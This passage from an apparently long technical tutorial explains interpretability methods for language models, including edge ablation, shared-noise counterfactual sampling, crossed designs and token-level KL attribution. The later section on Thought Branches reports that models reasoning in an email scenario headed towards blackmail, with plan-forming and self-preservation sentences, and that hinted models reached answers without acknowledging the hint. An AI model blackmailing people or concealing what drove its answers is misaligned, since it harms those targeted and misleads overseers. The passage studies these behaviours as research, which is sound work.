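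*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines which edges a model uses to complete sentences according to whether something is alive. Cutting the 20 top-ranked edges in Qwen 3 4B reduced faithfulness, a measure of how much of the model's normal performance remains, to 0.015. Cutting the most damaging of several lower-ranked sets of 20 reduced it only to 0.583, so the damage depended on which edges were cut, not just how many. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing 400 top-ranked edges with 400 random ones, averaged over 20 random draws. Both controls would suit an experiment on generated text, but the animacy result concerns short completions, so we don't know from it whether cutting the same edges would damage a page of prose.

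### Scores for one circuit

Researchers use edge ablation most often to test a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they believe accounts for some behaviour. They keep the circuit and ablate everything else, which tests whether the circuit alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Li and colleagues did nearly the reverse. They cut only a few edges, which tests whether the model needs them.

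For the indirect-object task, the usual faithfulness score is

100 × (score of correct name − score of other name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model).

A score of 100 percent means that the circuit alone gives the correct name a higher logit than the wrong name by the same margin as the full model. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first described the circuit in GPT-2 small, reported 87 percent. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, changing one design choice at a time.

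The original researchers defined the circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection between the heads inside it, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated all the edges outside the circuit, the scores were substantially higher. At the token positions specified in the circuit, the median was well over 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit exaggerates the model's preference for the correct name, so these higher scores are not better results. The ablated edges must include some that normally reduce that preference.

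The original circuit specifies the token positions where each head matters, such as the second mention of the repeated name. Miller and colleagues got consistently lower scores when they ablated at all positions than when they followed the circuit's positions. Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the correct name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the score is 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 300 percent, which average 175. On the real prompts, too, averaging the separate percentages gave a substantially higher result. Those percentages varied widely, and a few reached tens of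 thousands. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had made all the same choices. They advise testing a circuit in the form in which it was defined, with edge ablations if it consists of edges and at particular positions if it specifies them. Because these choices vary, "we ablated the circuit" could mean any of several different experiments in a comparison of transcripts.

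### Edges at particular positions

In a graph with 11,611 edges, each edge covers every token position. Haklay and colleagues argue that this hides much of what a model does. If cutting an edge changes the result by +100 at one position and −100 at another, the changes sum to zero, and the edge appears unimportant. The opposite error is also possible, since an edge with a small effect at many positions can rank above one with a large effect at a single position.

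In the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the first error, allowing scores to cancel across positions, changed 17.1 percent of the edges in the top 1 percent of the ranking. Rankings made with one method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9 percent. For the second error, the corresponding figures were 17.5 and 3.6 percent.

Their own method gives every component a separate node at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which run through the attention heads. For a head at position t that reads from an earlier position s, there are three such edges:

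- Replacing the value at s changes what the head brings over from s, but not how much attention it pays to s.
- Replacing the key at s changes how much attention s receives, and the softmax then redistributes the rest among the other positions.
- Replacing the query at t, for its comparison with s only, changes the attention from the other side.

In one task, the model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits that distinguish between positions were about as faithful on this task as circuits that don't, and had orders of magnitude fewer edges, because they can leave out an edge at the positions where it has no effect.

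Giving each pair of positions its own edges makes the graph much larger to search. A text of 300 tokens has 300 × 301 / 2 = 45,150 pairs in which a position is matched with itself or an earlier one. With three edges per pair, a single head has 135,450 such edges. Researchers who work with longer texts therefore tend to group positions, for example by blocking attention from one sentence to another.

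Haklay and colleagues also group positions, to combine results from sentences of different lengths. They divide each sentence into a set of labelled spans, which they call a schema. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, although "Black Plague" has more tokens. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the schemas. When they also told it which tokens most affected the model's answer, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from schemas designed by people. But all the sentences must contain the same spans in the same order, and two freely written answers to the same question rarely do.

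### Edge ablation while the model writes

During generation, a researcher has to decide whether to cut the edge at the prompt's tokens, the tokens the model writes, or both. The choice matters because, to avoid repeating work, the program stores the keys and values each head computes and reuses them for every new token. If an ablation changes the input of head v at a prompt token, the program stores a changed key and value there, and every later token that attends to that position uses them.

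| Edge cut at | Keys and values stored for the prompt | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens only | Changed | Does the answer depend on what the edge carried while the model processed the prompt? |
| Generated tokens only | Unchanged | Does the answer depend on what the edge carries while the model writes? |
| Both | Changed | Does the answer depend on the edge at all? |

An ablation that covers only generated tokens cannot affect the first word of the answer, because the model draws that word from the distribution at the last prompt token. If the answer begins with "Yes" or "No", the ablation may start too late to change anything important.

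Stored keys and values also complicate switching an ablation off. Suppose a researcher cuts an edge for the first 50 tokens of an answer and then restores it. The program still holds the keys and values it computed for those tokens while the edge was cut, so the ablation continues to influence the text. The researcher can replace them by running the text so far through the unmodified model. The ablation then influences later text only through the words already written. Continuing the same text once with the old keys and values and once with the new ones would show how much of a later difference comes from the stored values.

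Splitting a head's input gives finer control. If the researcher changes only the query input, head v stores its normal keys and values. But its output at that position still changes, and components after v compute their own keys and values from that output.

Edge ablation also becomes less clearly defined once the texts differ. Every receiver except v is supposed to get the original value of u. On a fixed text with only one edge cut, that is exactly u's value in the unmodified model, because u comes before v and v can't affect it. But once the ablated model writes a different word, u processes that word too, and its "original" value becomes its value on a text the baseline model never wrote. Copying values from the baseline run instead would insert information about words that aren't in the new text.

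For the same reason, the effect of an edge ablation doesn't stay on one route over a whole transcript. In the example with A and B, cutting the edge from A to the output isolates A's direct effect on a single next-token distribution. If the cut leads the program to draw a different token, the whole model processes that token at the next step, including the components that the ablation left intact. The text from then on reflects both the direct effect and the consequences of the changed token.

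Token positions cause a similar problem. "Cut this edge at token 12" is clear within the prompt, which is the same in every run, but positions in the answers stop lining up between runs, as they did with the donor text in resample ablation. The researcher needs a rule that applies to any text, such as cutting the edge at every generated token or at the last token of each sentence, and the rule can select different numbers of tokens in different runs. The edges chosen on a short prompt also may not be the ones the model relies on several paragraphs into its answer, since Franco and colleagues found that even changing the order of two names changes which edges matter.

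## Why two transcripts differ

Once two runs have written different words, those words make the runs differ further, whatever the intervention is doing at that point. To attribute a difference to the intervention, a researcher has to separate its effect from everything else that determines the next token. The token at position t is

x(t) = f(c, x(1), ..., x(t−1), g(t)),

where c is the condition, x(1) to x(t−1) are the earlier tokens, including the prompt, and g(t) stands for the random numbers that the sampling program uses at that position. Two transcripts can therefore have different tokens at the same position for three reasons:

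- Sampling chance: the program used different random numbers in the two runs.
- The intervention's effect on the present token: after the same text, the ablated model gives the next token different probabilities.
- Earlier tokens: the texts already differ, so the two runs are continuing different texts.

Two transcripts are identical up to the first token where they differ, so only chance and the intervention can explain that first difference. After it, tokens can also differ because earlier ones do. If two 300-token answers first differ at token 12, nearly all the differences a reader notices come after that token, where all three causes can operate.

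### How little one mismatch shows

In the toy case from the first section, the baseline model gives "test", "real" and "odd" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the ablated model gives them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. Two independent runs of the baseline model pick the same token with probability

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.46.

For one baseline run and one ablated run, the probability is

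0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.40.

Two tokens therefore differ 54 percent of the time when both come from the baseline model and 60 percent of the time when one comes from the ablated model. Suppose a researcher knows that the first token came from the baseline model and thinks the second is equally likely to have come from either. If the tokens differ, the probability that the second came from the ablated model rises from 50 percent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.54), or about 53 percent. A single pair of tokens gives little evidence of the ablation, even though the ablation moved a fifth of the probability from one word to another.

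### Using the same random numbers in both runs

A researcher can remove most of the sampling chance by giving both runs the same random numbers. How well this works depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. The Gumbel-max method does it in these steps:

1. For each token i in the vocabulary, draw a number u(i) evenly between 0 and 1 and convert it to g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)). Values produced this way follow the Gumbel distribution, and about 98 percent of them lie between −1.5 and 4.6.
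2. Add g(i) to the token's score z(i).
3. Choose the token with the largest sum.
4. In the other run, add the same g(i) to the other model's scores at the same position, and again choose the largest sum.

Each run on its own is as random as before, because this method picks every token with exactly its softmax probability. The sum for token j stays below a value y with probability exp(−exp(z(j) − y)). Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens other than i, then averaging over the possible values y of token i's own sum, gives the probability that token i has the largest sum. This equals exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), the softmax formula.

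Here is one draw for the toy case, with the logarithms of the probabilities as scores:

| Token | Noise | Baseline score | Baseline sum | Ablated score | Ablated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "test" | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | −0.92 | −0.72 |
| "real" | 0.60 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −0.09 |
| "odd" | −0.30 | −2.30 | −2.60 | −2.30 | −2.60 |

The baseline model writes "test" and the ablated model writes "real". If the noise for "test" had been 1.00 instead of 0.20, its sums would have been 0.49 and 0.08, and both models would have written "test".

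If p and q are the two distributions, both models pick token i with probability

1 / Σ max(p(j)/p(i), q(j)/q(i)), summed over all tokens j.

This gives 0.40 for "test", 0.30 for "real" and 0.083 for "odd", so two runs with shared Gumbel noise agree with probability of about 0.78. The maximum for any method of pairing the draws is 0.80. This is the sum of each token's smaller probability across the two runs, 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10. Shared noise also makes a mismatch far more informative, because two runs with the same noise never differ without an intervention. The first mismatch therefore shows that the ablation changed the scores at that position, but not that the change was large or related to what the researcher was looking for.

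Small changes still accumulate, as in the earlier 300-token example. If even the best pairing fails on 1 percent of tokens, the probability that 200 tokens all match is only about 0.13, and half of all pairs have split by token 69. After a pair splits, the two runs still share their random numbers but not their text. If one answer contains an extra word, the random number for token 80 applies to a different point in the sentence, so the two runs no longer use it for comparable choices.

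### Recovering the noise behind a text

Two research groups independently applied the method to language models. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory, and regenerate the same noise for the second run. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead infer noise from a finished text, so they can start from a transcript even if nobody saved its random numbers.

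To do this, they run the original model on the text to get each token's score at each position. The token that appears in the text must have had the largest sum of score and noise, so they first draw a value for that sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ exp(z(j)). For every other token, they draw a sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, allowing only values below the winning sum. Subtracting the scores from the sums leaves the noise. This gives one set of noise values that could have produced the text. Repeating the draws gives a different set, so the same transcript can have several counterfactual versions.

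Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of three kinds of change to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. None was an ablation, but the method would work for one too, since it needs only two sets of scores. They edited single facts with MEMIT, which alters weights in the MLP blocks, so that the edited GPT2-XL would place the Louvre in Rome or koalas in New Zealand. They steered activations towards truthfulness or from male towards female biographies. They also compared Llama with its instruction-tuned version. For each comparison, they took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, had the original model continue each for up to 25 tokens, and generated the counterfactual continuation. Few of these sentences were related to the changes, so a precise intervention should have left most of the continuations the same.

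Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, relative to length. By this measure, MEMIT had the smallest side effects, with a distance of 10 to 15 percent. For each of the two MEMIT edits, four of five randomly chosen continuations were identical to the originals. In the one that differed for the koala edit, the edited model placed the species *Naarda plenirena* in Switzerland and Italy instead of Mexico and Central America. Gender steering in GPT2-XL changed all five examples, including one about the Belfast Agreement.

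When the text did concern the edited fact, other details changed too. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome in the counterfactual version, and the rest still named Paris. In one original, Bernard le Gendre establishes the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the counterfactual Pope Hadrian establishes it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such extra changes come either from side effects of the edit or from the model's existing associations between a place and the text that follows it. Using shared noise can't distinguish these explanations. The pope may appear because the edit altered the model's computation at that token, or because the text now says "Rome", in which case the unedited model might also have continued that sentence with a pope.

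Chatzi and colleagues changed only words in the text, so their results isolate the effect of earlier tokens. Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island and ends up alone. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh sampling noise, the new story departed from the original within a few words. With the same sampling noise as the original, it stayed identical for more than a sentence, until the captain sighted the island. It then diverged and ended with her lost love returning. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

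They also replaced one token in answers to 2,000 chat prompts, twice per answer, and regenerated what followed. For both models they tested, shared noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, across a range of temperatures and other sampling settings. But even with shared noise and no intervention inside the model, changing a single token often altered the rest of the text.

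### The counterfactual depends on the noise model

Even with shared noise, what the ablated model would have written in the same run can depend on the sampling program. The model supplies only probabilities. The program supplies the random numbers, and different programs can turn the same numbers into different tokens while reproducing those probabilities.

Another standard method, inverse transform sampling, lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number, and chooses the token whose stretch contains it. The tokens can be in any order. For a single run the order makes no difference, but for a pair of runs it does:

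| How the program pairs the draws | Both runs pick the same token | When the baseline writes "odd", the ablated model does too |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 40% | 10% |
| Shared Gumbel noise | 78% | 83% |
| One shared number, order "test", "real", "odd" | 80% | 100% |
| One shared number, order "real", "odd", "test" | 70% | 0% |

In every row, each model writes each word exactly as often as it should, so a researcher can't tell which row is correct by sampling from the two models, no matter how many samples they collect.

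Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and give two reasons for choosing Gumbel noise. The first is that if a choice comes from adding independent noise to fixed scores, only Gumbel noise reproduces softmax probabilities when there are more than two options. This assumption about choices has a long history in the study of human decisions. The second is that the method has counterfactual stability, which means that a token can only change to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. In the toy case, "odd" may turn into "real" but never into "test". Other methods also have this property, including both orderings of the single shared number in the toy case, which give opposite answers about "odd". Chatzi and colleagues add that other researchers have found cases where stability permits counterfactuals it was meant to rule out. In Chatzi and colleagues' own comparison, inverse transform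 sampling produced texts further from the originals than Gumbel noise did, but closer than fresh noise did.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on counterfactual versions of student writing, puts this freedom to practical use. It uses recovered noise as an adjustable control on how closely new text resembles a reference.

The choice of pairing affects claims about individual texts and any measure computed from pairs, including edit distance. Claims about rates are unaffected, since the share of ablated runs that contain some behaviour is the same under every pairing. Pairing is best used to remove avoidable noise from a comparison, and a statement that one sentence "would have been" another should name the sampling method.

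### Why temperature zero is not a solution

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is a simpler way to remove chance, but it distorts the size of the intervention's effect. In the toy case, the baseline model now always writes "test" and the ablated model always writes "real", so a shift of 20 percentage points looks like a complete reversal. If the ablation had instead changed the probabilities of "test" and "real" to 0.45 and 0.44, both models would write "test" and the transcripts would not show the 15-point shift.

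Near-ties between tokens cause the most trouble. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.451 and 0.449, a change of less than 0.005 in the difference between their scores reverses the choice. Almost any intervention could do that, including one unrelated to the topic. All later text follows from that choice, so two greedy transcripts can look completely different because of one negligible change, and rerunning the comparison would reproduce the difference.

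Even greedy decoding may not be repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 1,000 runs of the large open model Qwen3-235B on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each at temperature zero and 1,000 tokens long. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match in full less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

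The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Variation is often blamed instead on a graphics processor's parallel units finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't apply to the ordinary running of a language model, where repeating exactly the same computation gives exactly the same numbers.

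When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. These versions are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation. SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, now offers a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

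Ablation experiments have the same problem, because the ablation code can change how the computer groups its calculations. A researcher can check for this by running the baseline with the ablation code set to write back the original values. If the text changes, part of any later difference comes from the software. The check is also useful with shared noise, because rounding can change which of two nearly equal sums is larger, just as it can change the result of a near-tie under greedy decoding.

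### Continuing one condition's text under the other

With sampling chance removed or averaged out, the intervention's continuing effect still has to be separated from the effect of the text it has already changed. A crossed design does this by stopping each run at some point and continuing its text under both conditions. Suppose a researcher cuts answers after 100 tokens and counts how often some behaviour appears in the remainder, with these invented results:

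| First 100 tokens written by | Remainder written by | Remainders with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | Baseline model | 10% |
| Baseline model | Ablated model | 20% |
| Ablated model | Baseline model | 40% |
| Ablated model | Ablated model | 60% |

The rate is 10 percent when the baseline model continues its own opening and 60 percent when the ablated model continues its own. When the baseline model continues the ablated model's opening, the rate is 40 percent, so the text of the opening alone accounts for 30 of the 50 points, and ablating the model during the continuation adds the other 20. When the ablated model continues the baseline's opening, the rate is 20 percent, so the ablation adds 10 points and the change of opening adds 40. The two splits differ because the ablation has a larger effect after the ablated model's opening than after the baseline's, so a report should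 give all four rates.

Only the words should cross from one condition to the other, so the researcher has to recompute the stored keys and values from the text, as when switching off an ablation partway through an answer. The uncrossed runs need the same stop and restart so that all four conditions are treated alike. The crossing isolates the effect on the present token only for the first token after the cut, because each continuation then starts to add differences through its own text. By moving the cut from early to late, the researcher can find when the words already written become enough to produce the behaviour.

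Chatzi and colleagues used a related idea on fictional census records written by Llama 3 8B-Instruct. They changed a person's sex in a record and regenerated the income in two ways, once with the occupation and other entries in between held fixed, and once with those entries regenerated too. In both versions, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the record was changed to say they were women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when it was changed to say they were men. The results varied more when the entries in between were regenerated. The median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal, so comparing only the medians would have missed this difference.

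### Transplanted reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a design similar to the crossed design, but they changed the prompt rather than the activations. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times each way and found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of runs giving the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose one transcript that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

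They then cut the reasoning after each sentence, attached the part before the cut to the prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the attached text grew longer, usually gradually rather than in a jump at one sentence. So the hint worked at least partly through the reasoning it had shaped, which still influenced the answer after the hint was removed. One sign of the hint's effect on the reasoning was that the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30 percent less often when the hint was present.

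Some of that rise would occur without any hint, however. Macar and colleagues picked transcripts that ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that is about to conclude "B" will usually lead to "B" whatever prompted it. Transplanting unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise is due to this selection. They also transplanted only from hinted text to an unhinted prompt. Transplanting unhinted text into a hinted prompt would show how strongly the hint still affects the answer when the reasoning so far was written without it.

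An ablation could also differ from a hint because an ablated model may write sentences that the baseline model almost never would. A model without the hint can plausibly write much the same reasoning as one with it. Other experiments in *Thought Branches* suggest that this difference matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were heading towards blackmail, in a scenario similar to Anthropic's email test. Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in another context changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences with the same kind of meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some insertions blackmail disappeared entirely. Sentences from the other sources also had no effect on the reasoning just after them about a quarter of the time, compared with 11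 percent for those the model produced at that point. If a baseline model is similarly unaffected by an odd opening written under ablation, a crossed design will underestimate how much the earlier text contributed.

An idea missing at one point in a transcript can also appear later. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence by resampling from that point, the models often expressed the same idea later. When the researchers did not account for this, different kinds of sentence seemed about equally important to the decision to blackmail. When they counted only runs in which the idea never came back, sentences that formed a plan had a clearer effect, while statements about self-preservation had almost none and were easy to remove. A striking sentence that appears only in the baseline transcript may therefore have had little influence on how that transcript ended.

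Macar and colleagues' test of hiring decisions gives a rough idea of how much of the difference between two conditions can be carried by the text the model writes. Qwen3-8B judged the same résumés under names that suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Across eight résumés, the kinds of sentence in the model's reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five. This figure comes from a regression on finished transcripts, not from resampling, so some of the effect attributed to a sentence may be due to earlier text that had already settled the decision. They found that writing "Therefore, the answer is no" has almost no effect of its own, even though a "no" follows it 99 percent of the time.

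## Tracing the change to tokens on a fixed text

In a fixed-text comparison, also called teacher forcing, the researcher gives both models the same finished text and records the next-token distribution at every position. This removes sampling chance and the effect of differences in earlier tokens, so apart from rounding, any difference comes from the intervention. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, uses a fixed answer for this reason when it measures how changing one reasoning step affects later ones.

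"Token-level attribution" can mean a list of the output tokens that the intervention made more or less likely, or a list of the positions where the intervention caused those changes. These positions can be far from the affected tokens. For example, if an ablation removes a person's name from the residual stream at token 5, and the model needs the name to predict token 80, the probabilities at token 80 change because of the ablation at token 5.

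### How much each token changed

For the token x(t) that stands at position t in the text, the log-probability difference is

d(t) = ln p(x(t) | earlier tokens, ablated) − ln p(x(t) | earlier tokens, baseline).

Its unit is the nat. A difference of 0.693 nats doubles a token's probability and a difference of −0.693 halves it. A second measure, the KL divergence, covers every token the model could have written at that position. With p for the baseline distribution and q for the ablated one,

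KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)), summed over all tokens i.

In the toy case, the numbers are:

| Next token | Baseline p | Ablated q | Log-probability difference, ln(q/p) | Contribution to the KL, p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "test" | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.405 | 0.243 |
| "real" | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.511 | −0.153 |
| "odd" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.090 |

If the fixed text has "odd" at this position, the log-probability difference is zero, but the KL is still 0.090. A researcher who compares only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text would miss the shift from "test" to "real". The KL reflects that shift but doesn't show which words were involved, so it is best to use both measures.

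Because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the log-probability differences add up:

d(1) + d(2) + ... + d(n) = ln [P(text | ablated) / P(text | baseline)].

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole text. For example, the sentence "It is only a test" might have differences of 0.00, −0.02, −0.70, +0.01 and −0.41 (invented numbers). They add up to −1.12, so the ablated model gives the sentence about a third (exp(−1.12)) of the probability that the baseline does. Most of the fall comes from "only". The −0.41 for "test" doesn't include any effect of "only" becoming less likely, because both models are given "It is only a" when they predict "test".

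The same sum measures how strong the evidence is that one model rather than the other wrote a text. Having both models' probabilities at every position makes a short text far more informative than its words alone. In the previous section, a single mismatch between two sampled tokens moved the probability only from 50 to about 53 percent. If every position shifts as much as in the toy case, a baseline text of 33 tokens will on average have a log-likelihood ratio of 33 × 0.090, or about 3 nats, in the baseline's favour, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1.

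KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the toy case, it is 0.090 from baseline to ablated and 0.093 from ablated to baseline. The gap can be much larger when one model gives almost no probability to a token that the other often writes. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026), which studies models that produce both a written rationale and physical actions, takes the KL from the undisturbed distribution to the disturbed one and averages it over the rationale. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is 0.023 in the toy case. The paper records both the mean and the largest value along the text, because the largest value helps when an intervention changes a few positions a lot and the rest hardly at all.

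The paper also uses the measure to set the strength of a control intervention. Researchers often compare an intervention with a random direction of the same length, but the random direction usually disturbs the output less. The paper therefore scales the random direction until it produces the same average divergence as the real intervention.

### From positions to whole texts

The per-position KLs also add up to the KL between two models' distributions over whole texts, provided the sum is averaged over openings that the first model writes (*Sparse but Critical*, 2026). *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out that the equality fails when the openings come from somewhere else. Adding up the KL along an encyclopedia article therefore measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ on that article, but it doesn't give the divergence between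 the texts they would write themselves.

When the openings do come from the baseline model, the total limits how much behaviour can change. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour can differ between the two conditions by at most

√(KL/2).

In the toy case this gives √0.045, or 21 percentage points, and the rates of "test" and "real" actually differ by 20. For answers of 300 tokens with an average KL of only 0.001 per position, the total is 0.3 and the limit is 39 points. A very small divergence at each position can therefore allow a large difference in the model's behavior. Finding out whether there is one requires comparing rates over many rollouts.

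### A change of prompt, traced through internal edits

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to address both questions for long answers. It studies changes to the prompt and intervenes inside the model only to analyse their effects, so its results are about the influence of a sentence rather than the function of a component. But its method can be applied to ablation with little alteration.

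They used Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with readers' verdicts on whether the author behaved badly. The control prompt contained an anecdote and asked whether the author was in the wrong. The other prompt added one sentence: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." Two small open reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, answered both. The suggestion lowered Gemma's agreement with the readers' verdicts from 76.2 to 72.6 percent and DeepSeek's from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. The models seldom mentioned the suggestion, so reading the transcripts would have revealed little about why the verdicts changed. Using a keyword search followed by manual checks, the researchers found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma answers and 113 of 500 DeepSeek answers acknowledged it.

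Their analysis has four steps:

1. Generate one answer under each prompt, then run both answers under both prompts and record the next-token distributions.
2. Train a small network, the edit module, to imitate the change of prompt from inside. At every position it reads the residual stream h near the middle of the model and adds a vector z = F(h). Training adjusts F so that the model with one prompt, plus the edits, gives the distributions it would have given with the other prompt.
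3. Estimate how much each position's edit contributes to that match.
4. Remove single edits, rerun the later layers, and see whether the estimates were right.

To save computation, the comparison at each position covers only the 64 most likely tokens under each prompt, plus the token that appears in the text, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. At 90 percent of positions, these tokens accounted for at least about 99.3 percent of the probability, so the comparison left out little.

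Im and colleagues measure success by recovery, the share of the original KL between the two prompts that the edits remove. If the KL is 0.10 without edits and 0.06 with them, recovery is 40 percent. The module reached 47.8 percent for DeepSeek. When they instead trained it to reproduce the internal activations under the other prompt, the activations matched better, but recovery of the output fell to 20.4 percent. For Gemma, recovery could become negative, meaning that the edited model was further from its target than the unedited one.

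For the third step they used Integrated Gradients, a general method for dividing a change in a network's output among its inputs. Let U be the reduction in KL that the edits achieve. The contribution of the edit at position j is

C(j) = z(j) · (average gradient of U with respect to the edit at j, as all edits grow from zero to full size).

They averaged over 16 steps, for the same reason that researchers average gradients in edge attribution patching. With enough steps, the contributions add up to U.

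To test these estimates, they took the five edits with the largest estimated contributions in each answer and five random others, set each to zero in turn, and measured how much worse the match got. They then computed the rank correlation between the estimates and the measured effects, which is 1 if both put the edits in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also tried the size of each edit as a simpler alternative to the estimates.

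| Median rank correlation with the effect of removing the edit | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, another gradient method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Integrated Gradients ordered the edits best, although for DeepSeek the size of the edit alone did nearly as well. The choice of edits also makes the estimates look better, since five edits with extreme scores and five ordinary ones are easier to order than ten ordinary ones. When Im and colleagues included every token in ten sample answers, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most tokens have scores so close to zero that their order is mostly noise. The method seems reasonable for finding a handful of important positions, but much less reliable for ranking several hundred tokens.

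### What the important positions turned out to be

The highest contributions often fell on tokens with no content of their own. A token type with no special importance would be in the top 5 percent of tokens by contribution about 5 percent of the time. In Gemma's records, 29.5 percent of the four-space indents and 23.1 percent of the blank lines were in the top 5 percent. For DeepSeek, the leading tokens included "wrong", at 34.1 percent, and "author", at 22.8 percent, both of which appear in the question. The full stop, at 5.2 percent for Gemma and 5.3 percent for DeepSeek, is on the list of most frequent tokens only because it is common.

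An edit at one token can affect the wording further on. In one example, the author of an anecdote had complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. An edit at a single indent in Gemma's answer imitated removing the suggestion. Later in the answer, "behavior" and "handling" became more likely relative to "service" as the thing the attendants had done badly, and "pressured" and "unfairly" became more likely relative to "dismissed" as descriptions of how they had treated the author. A reader who marked the changed words would have missed the indent where the edit was made.

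The edit module might use a route that the original model doesn't, so Im and colleagues also tested the original model by activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. Because the prompts differ in length, they matched activations by their position in the answer. They patched the question, the filler tokens in the answer, or both. Filler meant line breaks in both models, plus indentation for Gemma and punctuation for DeepSeek.

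Patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4 percent of the KL for Gemma, and patching the question alone recovered 11.3 percent for DeepSeek. Patching both recovered 16.2 percent for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek. These figures were about 2.3 to 8.1 times those from patching the same number of random positions, so the locations do matter. More than four fifths of the difference remained, although Im and colleagues write of "a substantial part" of the suggestion's influence. Some of the difference may persist because the suggestion stays in the prompt during patching, and every unpatched position can still attend to it. The experiment also covers only one suggestion, one dataset and two small models, and indents could matter this much only for a model that formats its reasoning as indented lists.

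A researcher wouldn't have to train an edit module for an ablation, since the edits are already known. They can divide the resulting KL among positions with Integrated Gradients, or ablate one position at a time and rerun the fixed text. Rerunning is slower but involves no approximation. The separate effects may still not sum to the total KL, because two positions may carry the same information and each can make up for the loss of the other.

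### Cutting attention to one sentence

Long reasoning has too many tokens to test one by one, so *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) tests sentences instead. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The answers averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

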